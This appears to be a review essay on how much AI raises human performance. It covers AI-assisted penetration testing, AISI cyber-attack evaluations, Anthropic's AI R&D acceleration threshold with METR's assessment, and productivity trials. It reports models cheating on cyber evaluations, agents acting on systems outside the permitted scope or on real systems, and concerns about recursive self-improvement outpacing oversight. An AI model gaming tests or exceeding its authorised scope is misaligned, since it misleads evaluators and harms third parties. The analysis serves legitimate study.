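*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people alone, people with an agent, and the agent alone. The 40 participants did penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched participants in pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours on an identical test network, and experts gave each confirmed finding 1 to 8 points for severity.

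| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Runs with out-of-scope actions | 2 | 15 | 1 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. Because the pairs had similar experience, the main comparison does not show whether beginners gained more than experts.

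The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, as AI alone often did in diagnosis and biology, but people with the agent got further into the network. The agent alone spent its time on a target where it found many weaknesses but no way further in. One participant saw the agent stall on the same target and moved it to another, which led to the internal network. Another asked the agent to keep looking after it had concluded that nothing was left to try, and it got through. A third accepted a similar conclusion from the agent and stopped.

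Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper attacks still needed a person. The examples support that, but the single run without a person is weak evidence. Even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as people using it, a single run would fail 35% of the time.

These studies suggest that agents reduce the value of knowing commands, writing code and recognising standard problems. Careful prompting also matters less, since the agent can look up much of what a chatbot user would have to describe. In the penetration tests, judging which approach was worth more time still helped, at least with that model, and so did checking the results. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings reported by people with AI, compared with about a fifth of those from people without it. They rejected some of the findings from people with AI because the evidence did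 not support them.

Keeping control of the agent is a separate skill. People with the agent tried 505 times to test systems outside the permitted area, most of them by four participants, compared with eight times for people without it. Professional testers have to prevent this. It can also matter to criminals, who have no permitted area, because an agent that touches systems it was not told to may still attract attention.

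Other requirements have more to do with access than security skill. The user needs to install the agent, pay for it, and find a capable model that won't refuse. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and that this required no technical sophistication from the operator. Safeguards can keep people from using the best models this way, but that protection may be brief because users can run and modify open-weight models themselves. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

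A trial of a chat assistant therefore measures some skills that an agent's user doesn't need. It may correctly find that novices with a chatbot fail because they can't carry out the advice, but that finding may be weak evidence about novices with an agent. It can also miss the risk that an agent does things its user did not intend. The Copilot trials have a similar limitation as evidence about coding agents, but the difference between using a chat assistant and using an agent may be larger here because the novices started with much less skill.

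### Do test environments overstate what AI can do?

Mythos Preview attacked an easier target than many real companies. AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

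The commentary *How good is Mythos?* adds that finishing the simulation was a smaller advance than it sounded. The older Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. Across several cyber tests, Mythos Preview performed about as well as earlier progress would have predicted, or slightly better. These results count against a sudden jump, but steady progress can still produce a dangerous model.

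Test programs are also small. Doria and colleagues found that strong agents read code from across the whole program and seldom went back to it, which works only if the program fits in the model's working memory. Depending on the type of program, 2% to 39% of a set of 4,000 real programs were too large even for a model that can hold a million tokens. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut could get credit for an attack it didn't carry out.

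However, many tests also limit what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that its shorter tasks cap models at 2.5 million tokens and use simple scaffolding to compare models over time, and that both lead to underestimates of what the models can do. On the simulated networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's broader warning that low-budget evaluations can make a model look safer than it is.

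A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. That difference could be due to chance, but the later version also solved a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Harder tests have since addressed part of the objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions.

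In October 2026, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* described a small number of runs in which agents with internet access had acted against real systems. These runs weaken the idea that agents' abilities exist only in simulations, though they don't show that agents could defeat a well-defended company.

Many real targets are not well defended. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can now exploit many systems that are missing security updates, or will be able to very soon. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, which a test against a passive system leaves out. They want future tests to include people who can detect and respond to an attack, even though such tests cost more and their results will depend on the defenders' skill.

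## Researchers inside an AI company

Besides its biological thresholds, Anthropic has one for uplift within the company, which is met when AI has doubled the pace of its AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects. Researchers may need to work three to ten times as fast for overall progress to double, so neither statement means that AI has made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive.

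### What the threshold covers

The concern is that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer keep track of it. In the document it filed with US regulators before selling shares, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses its model Claude to accelerate its own work (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with both the fastest sustained pace Anthropic reached without much help from AI and the pace it would expect now without that help. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely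 to lead to even greater acceleration.

A forecast is enough to meet the threshold, because Anthropic can either "observe or expect" the doubling. Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review.

### Surveys, code counts, benchmarks and interviews

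Anthropic can't build one version of its next model with AI and another without it, so nobody can measure this kind of uplift with an ordinary control group. The evidence comes from comparing the company with its own past, or from what staff believe.

Staff report large gains from AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reports that the median answer in a March 2026 Anthropic survey was a fourfold increase in output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites later informal reports of about twelvefold uplift. But self-reports proved unreliable in METR's first trial, and a badly designed survey adds further problems. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a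 missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who have thought carefully about AI uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and accounting for low-value tasks they would not have done without AI. This might produce better-reasoned answers, but people who think a lot about uplift may also be the most enthusiastic AI users.

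Counting output avoids relying on what people believe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of that code may be padding. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. But padding probably explains only part of Anthropic's increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch to wordier code is less likely to explain the later increases.

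Benchmarks measure the models that the research produces. They are easy to rerun, but Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Progress can accelerate for other reasons. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

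Interviews can show which parts of the work AI has taken over and what still holds researchers back. They can't give a precise estimate of the speedup, and their value depends on who takes part. In its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, but only one interview with a member of Anthropic's staff.

### METR's assessment

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's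 systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement relative to the earlier period |
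|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR got a lower result when it included all developers' models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

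The estimate of 1.9 covers acceleration from all causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also warns that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look more impressive.

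Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe how much its findings depended on the redacted material.

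METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

In April, Anthropic said that AI's acceleration of its research was "well short" of a doubling. By August the evidence was closer to a doubling, but the company told the public that the speedup was less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. Yet it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor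 of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

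The September system cards did not change Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) that the Opus 5.5 card gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times. In its share filing in late October, Anthropic said it had not designated any of its current models, which would include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, as exceeding the threshold. METR contributed to both cards but did not endorse that conclusion. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold.

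Anthropic's statements then changed quickly. On 2 November it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 5 November METR published its assessment. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called the judgement uncertain. The next day, it told regulators that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

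Zinner argues that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading. But the doubling is measured across models, so it is unclear what it would mean for one model to meet it. Mowshowitz objects to the decision on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, also concludes from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

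The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, but its interval extends well above and below two. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average over a fixed period, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. If that fastest stretch was 10% quicker than METR's average, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. Even a clear doubling on benchmarks wouldn't show whether progress had doubled on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

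Waiting for clearer evidence means detecting an acceleration late, because the research behind a new model happens months before its scores appear. Suppose the pace of progress doubled on 1 January. At the end of June, the average pace over the previous 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old one. Letting a forecast trigger the threshold avoids this delay, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. In this case, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

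### From faster tasks to faster progress

A large speedup on some tasks becomes a smaller one overall because the other tasks still take as long as before. If AI speeds up a share p of a person's original working time by a factor of s, the total speedup is

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

When half the work becomes ten times faster and the rest does not change, the total speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the faster half took no time, the total speedup would be only 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

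The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers at Anthropic apparently don't. If coding used to take half of their time and they kept the same mix, they could at most double their output of code, because their other work would have to double too. An eightfold increase means they are writing far more code relative to their other work, so the total gain depends on how much the extra code is worth.

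Kwa estimates its value using a standard economic model in which extra code helps, but each addition helps less than the one before. The increase in a researcher's output is then

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers originally spent on coding. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa assumed the share of one half after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable, and a smaller share would give a smaller gain. The result hardly changes when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other research work, as long as people divide their time sensibly.

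The estimate changes more when Kwa allows for differences in the code. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If, in addition, nearly half of the new code is padding, it falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

The true figure could be higher because these calculations assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. AI can also make it worthwhile to do work researchers would otherwise skip, such as building a tool to inspect long experiments.

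Some of the new work may be worth very little. Kwa reports that METR staff generate a lot of code they would never write by hand, including an interface that shows how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. But if AI makes such a task 25 times faster and a researcher sensibly chooses to do it, the result should be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code that would take equally long to write by hand. That minimum may not hold if people write the code because it is fun.

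Faster researchers do not speed up the whole company by the same amount, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If researchers became 2.8 times as productive but had no extra computing power, research would move about 1.8 times as fast. To double its pace, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. This helps explain how Anthropic's staff could report large gains in April while the company said it was well short of doubling the pace of its research.

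Cotra's estimate of the necessary speedup is higher. Models improve partly through better algorithms and partly through more training compute, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms' improvement. If algorithms normally provide half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

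Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up by only the square root of the speedup in labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the pace of progress. Cotra adds that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace might require a tenfold speedup in labour.

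That is close to the twelvefold speedup some staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because staff reports may be inflated and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. Applying METR's guess about AI's share gives lower results. If AI alone raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate, Greenblatt's formula implies researchers became about 2.6 times as productive. Cotra's method, before the allowance for harder ideas, implies four to six times.

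### Which kinds of work gained most

The clearest difference is between carrying out research and deciding what research to do. In April, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. Months later, METR found that AI still could not on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that this could soon change. In observations from September, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

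Faster engineering can still improve research by letting people test more ideas, but only if they have good ideas to test. In a comment on Kwa's analysis, one reader described a product development team that could try more ideas at a lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

There is much less evidence on which researchers gain most. METR's public report does not give separate speedups for different stages of model training, and the published staff figures are medians or informal estimates for the whole company. A senior researcher with many untested ideas might gain more than a new one when AI can quickly turn each idea into an experiment, but a new researcher might gain more if the main obstacle was writing the code. Company-wide figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither can a benchmark trend, since everyone at the company contributes to the same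 models.

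## What explains the differences between the studies

The main studies of uplift differ in several ways at once:

| Study and users | Task | AI and scaffolding | Comparison | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: freelance programmers | Write a small web server | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Web search | Time | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues: company developers | Everyday coding | GitHub Copilot | No Copilot | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
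| Becker and colleagues: experienced open-source developers | Work on their own large projects | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | No generative AI | Time | 19% more |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: support agents | Customer chats | Suggested replies from a GPT-3 model | No tool, not randomised | Issues resolved per hour | 15% more |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: consultants | Plan a shoe launch | GPT-4 chat | No AI | Graded quality | 30% higher |
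| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: consultants | Pick the right brand | GPT-4 chat | No AI | Correct answers | 19 points lower |
| Otis and colleagues: Kenyan business owners | Run a business | GPT-4 assistant | No assistant | Revenue and profit | No clear average effect |
| Cruces and colleagues: Argentine adults | Answer a business email | GPT-4.1 with the report loaded | No assistant | Graded answer | Up 1.24 standard deviations (less educated) or 0.83 (more educated) |
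| Bean and colleagues: UK public | Medical scenarios | Chat with one of three 2024 models | Any other resource | Naming a relevant condition | At least 12 points lower |
| Goh and colleagues: US doctors | Difficult diagnoses | GPT-4 chat | Usual resources | Diagnostic score | 2 points higher, possibly chance |
| Qazi and colleagues: doctors with AI training | Difficult diagnoses | GPT-4o chat | Usual resources | Diagnostic score | 27.5 points higher |
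| Zhang and colleagues: biology novices | Hard written questions | Several 2025 models | Internet | Accuracy | Over 17%, against about 5% |
| Hong and colleagues: laboratory novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Several mid-2025 models | Internet | Completing the core sequence | 5.2%, against 6.6% |
| Anthropic: biologists with PhDs | Write a virology protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Critical failures out of 18 | 4.3, against 6.6 |
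| Aguirre and colleagues: novices and technical people | Simulated cyberattacks | 2025 chatbots | No AI | Completing the easiest chain | 18 points higher (novices) or 5 (technical) |
| Yu and colleagues: penetration testers | Find flaws in a test network | Claude Code with a DeepSeek model | No agent | Severity score | 66, against 27 |
| METR: Anthropic's staff | Develop AI models | Claude models | The company's own past | Rate of benchmark gains | About 1.9 times |

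No two of these cases differ in only one respect, so comparing them can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly varied one factor and kept the rest the same. Other trials randomised access to AI and compared its effect on, say, beginners and experts. They can show that one group gained more, but not why, because beginners and experts also differ in other ways, such as age and confidence.

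### The task, and who is better at it

The consultants' trial is good evidence that the task matters, because GPT-4 helped consultants with the shoe launch but hurt their performance on the brand case. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI within each task, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the reversal. However, they had designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

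*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found that AI helped more with analysis and writing than with tasks that also required other software, such as making a project timetable and emailing it. The study randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or no AI. AI raised pay, including bonuses for good work, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on the tasks that required other software. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the chatbots handled only text and had few tools, so poor scaffolding may account for part of it.

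A meta-analysis can cover many more tasks than a single study. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on older, non-generative AI. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

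The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than people alone (g = 0.74).

One experiment used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They also found better outcomes for creating content than for choosing between fixed options, but only 34 of their results involved creating content.

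The same researchers have since had AI agents search for and analyse newer studies. The October 2026 release of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Again, AI helped people more when it was better than they were.

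The two meta-analyses disagree on some other moderators. The 2024 analysis found that explanations from the AI made no clear difference, but the 2026 analysis links them to larger gains. Features such as the task, the users and the way they work with AI overlap across studies, so the researchers call these comparisons exploratory and say they cannot isolate causes. A reply to the 2024 paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that human–AI combinations may also have performed poorly because many experiments gave people little chance to learn from feedback.

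The setting seems to matter for programmers too. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 productivity results from 14 studies. The average effect was g = 0.33, but the paper's figures imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3. The average was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies.

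That 36% is not the effect of the task alone. Laboratory exercises are usually shorter and better defined than real work, and participants don't have to learn a large existing codebase. Research quality may also play a part. Studies with a lower risk of bias found an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

### Skill in the field

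Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, but they can randomly assign access to AI within each skill level and compare the gains. Less educated participants gained more in the Argentine trial, while in the Kenyan trial, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained more. Skill in the field therefore seems to affect uplift, but not always in the same direction.

Experienced people may also write better prompts, which makes the two kinds of skill hard to separate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, removed differences in prompting by giving scientists AI feedback they hadn't asked for. They randomised 34,340 preprints (papers that researchers share before peer review) from the first half of 2024. Authors in the AI group received an email with a link to comments on their paper, suggested titles and a grammar check. A language model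 produced this feedback by the same procedure for every paper. Authors in the control group received nothing.

The analysis covered the 31,020 papers that authors had not already revised when the feedback went out. In the following month, authors posted 44 revisions per 1,000 papers in the AI group and 39 in the control group, or about 13% more. The increase was about 20% for authors based only outside English-speaking countries, 19% for those early in their careers, 20% for those with a weaker citation record, and 26% for papers with fewer references. The estimates for the opposite groups were small and could have been due to chance.

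Nobody in this trial wrote a prompt, so prompting skill can't explain these differences. But the differences are uncertain, because the main results come from testing each group separately instead of testing the gap between groups. If the two language groups were equal in size, the gap between their effects would be roughly 1.5 standard errors, below the usual cut-off of about two for statistical significance. The four comparisons also overlap, since early-career researchers tend to have fewer citations.

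A revision isn't necessarily an improvement, and some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of the paper. The trial also had no group of authors who wrote their own prompts, so it can't show how large an effect prompting skill would have had.

### Skill with AI

Being good at a task appears to be a different ability from being good at doing it with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, they got 55.5% right. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone scored only 39%.

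One study estimated each person's ability alone and ability with AI separately, which predicted answers better than assuming a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so solo ability can predict about 12% of the variation in ability with AI (0.34 squared). Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64 and the share was about 41%. The abilities are distinct, but how different they appear depends on how well researchers measure them.

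People with higher solo ability still did better with AI, but their advantage was about half as large as when they worked alone. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI, a fall of about 35% in the standard deviation. This agrees with evidence that AI can narrow skill gaps, though there may still be a separate gap between people who use it well and people who don't.

People whose prompts took more account of the AI's knowledge did better when working with it, but not clearly better when working alone. The researchers used language models to score how well the prompts did this. They acknowledge that a clear prompt may get a good answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's knowledge, so the result doesn't show that teaching people to think about it would help.

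*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) also found that people who were more skilled at using AI gained more from it. The researchers recruited 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days learning how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either the free version of ChatGPT and nothing else, or any resource except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Neither grades nor prior knowledge clearly changed how much students benefited from ChatGPT.

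That result may be unreliable for three reasons. More people dropped out of the control group (20, compared with 9), so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. Anand and Idan list their measure of AI skill among students' self-assessments in one place, but elsewhere say they inferred it from behaviour. The subject was also language models, so skill at using them may have overlapped with knowledge of the subject.

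The experiment also randomly assigned novices with ChatGPT to different kinds of support. Those who received a roadmap of topics to study averaged 45%, compared with 38% for those without extra support. Those who studied four hours a day instead of three did no better, averaging 37%. Another group could study together, but the results section gives no score for it. The roadmap's advantage was not significant at the 5% level (p was between 0.05 and 0.10). The roadmap seemed to help students with less AI skill most, but that evidence is equally weak. If the effect is real, telling novices what to ask about may be more useful than giving them more time with the model.

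Students also differ in how they use AI once they have it. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python or game theory. Two thirds, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o while studying, but nobody could use it in the exam. The researchers then read the chats to see who copied answers, who tried a problem before asking, and who checked or corrected the AI.

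Students who tried the problem first, or who checked or corrected the AI's answers, generally did better than the control group, while those who copied gained little. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use AI actively. Students from higher-ranked universities were too, though this pattern was less clear. Controlling for how students used AI reduced the link between background and exam scores by 14% to 19% in game theory and by 30% to 32% in Python.

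The trial randomised access to AI, but students chose how to use it, and Yi and colleagues describe their findings about behaviour as associations. The students who checked answers may have been more motivated, and students can only correct errors they recognise. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, and it found no significant difference in benefit by university or prior knowledge in either course.

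The consultants' trial tested the effect of skill with AI more directly by randomising training in writing prompts. The training may have helped on one task and hurt on the other. Skill with AI is therefore a plausible reason for large differences between people, but most of the evidence is correlational.

### Scaffolding

Scaffolding appears to have had the largest effect in cybersecurity, where an agent solved challenges that most people using chatbots had failed to solve. The agent also ran on newer models, so scaffolding may not explain the whole difference.

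Randomized studies have tested smaller changes in procedure, such as whether doctors see the model's analysis before or after giving their own answer. The order made a difference of only three points, but adding better tools or automatic checks might matter more.

Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's own data, where users could converse with the AI, they improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

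### The date of the model

Random assignment gives fairly direct evidence of how much the model's age matters. In Merali's trial of 13 models, each year of model progress reduced the time people took by about 8%. Over three years, that would be a reduction of about 22%. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to more computing power in training and 44% to better methods.

The quality of people's work hardly changed from one model generation to the next, although the models' own output improved with computing power. Merali suggests that people stop once their work seems good enough. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since the bonus required a grade of 5 out of 7 and a higher grade earned nothing extra. But the average grade with AI was only 3.9, so the bonus still gave many people a reason to improve their work.

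*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial, randomised 300 professional translators in a similar way. They finished about 12% sooner for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the gain in speed was four times larger for less skilled translators. Evaluators who rely on results from one model may therefore misjudge both the average effect of a later model and the gap between users.

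Newer models may now bring much larger gains. METR's November pilot also randomised which model participants used, and the newer model gave a 1.8-fold speedup over the older one on a single task. However, Maier and colleagues found no rise in the average productivity effect as they added studies published from 2022 to 2025. They ordered studies by publication date and mixed different settings, so their analysis could miss a real improvement from newer models.

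### The control group and the measure

Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group uses instead of the new model. If people with the new model score 60, their uplift is 20 points over people who score 40 with no help, 10 over people who score 50 with a search engine, and 2 over people who score 58 with last year's chatbot. It is harder to determine how much of the difference between the studies this explains, because none of these trials randomised people to different alternatives.

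Anand and Idan's comparison is unusual because ChatGPT replaced books, videos and classmates instead of adding to them. A group with ChatGPT as well as those resources might have done better.

Different measures can also produce very different figures for the same people and tasks. In Merali's 2025 trial, AI raised the average grade by 18%, base pay per minute by 81%, and total pay per minute, including bonuses, by 146%. The last figure is the largest because it combines speed with an all-or-nothing bonus, so a modest rise in quality could double someone's pay.

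In studies of learning, the result also depends on whether people can use AI during the test, because a test with AI measures what they can do with the tool rather than what they have learned. Maier and colleagues found no clear average effect on programming students' exam scores, but the results differed significantly depending on whether students could use AI in the exam (p = 0.007).

### How chance makes people look different

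METR's first trial shows how large chance differences between people can be. Becker and colleagues' 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, so each did about eight with AI and eight without. Suppose the logarithms of one person's task times have a standard deviation of 1, which is an assumption, not a figure from the trial. The standard error of that person's estimated effect is then

√(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5

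If AI made every programmer exactly 19% slower, about six of the 16 would still appear faster with AI, given a standard error of 0.5. In a typical trial, the programmer with the best result would seem to take half as long with AI, and the one with the worst result almost three times as long, even though AI had slowed them all equally.

Adjusting for task difficulty helps somewhat. The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the logarithms of the forecast and actual times were equally correlated, the adjustment would reduce the standard error from 0.5 to about 0.4. Without the adjustment, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would require a single programmer to do 200 tasks in each of the two conditions, which would take 800 hours at two hours per task.

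Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why comparing groups takes so many more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose N people divide equally between two groups, such as novices and experts, and half of each group has AI. If scores have a standard deviation of σ within each of the four resulting cells, the standard errors are

average effect: 2σ ÷ √N

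difference between the two groups' effects: 4σ ÷ √N

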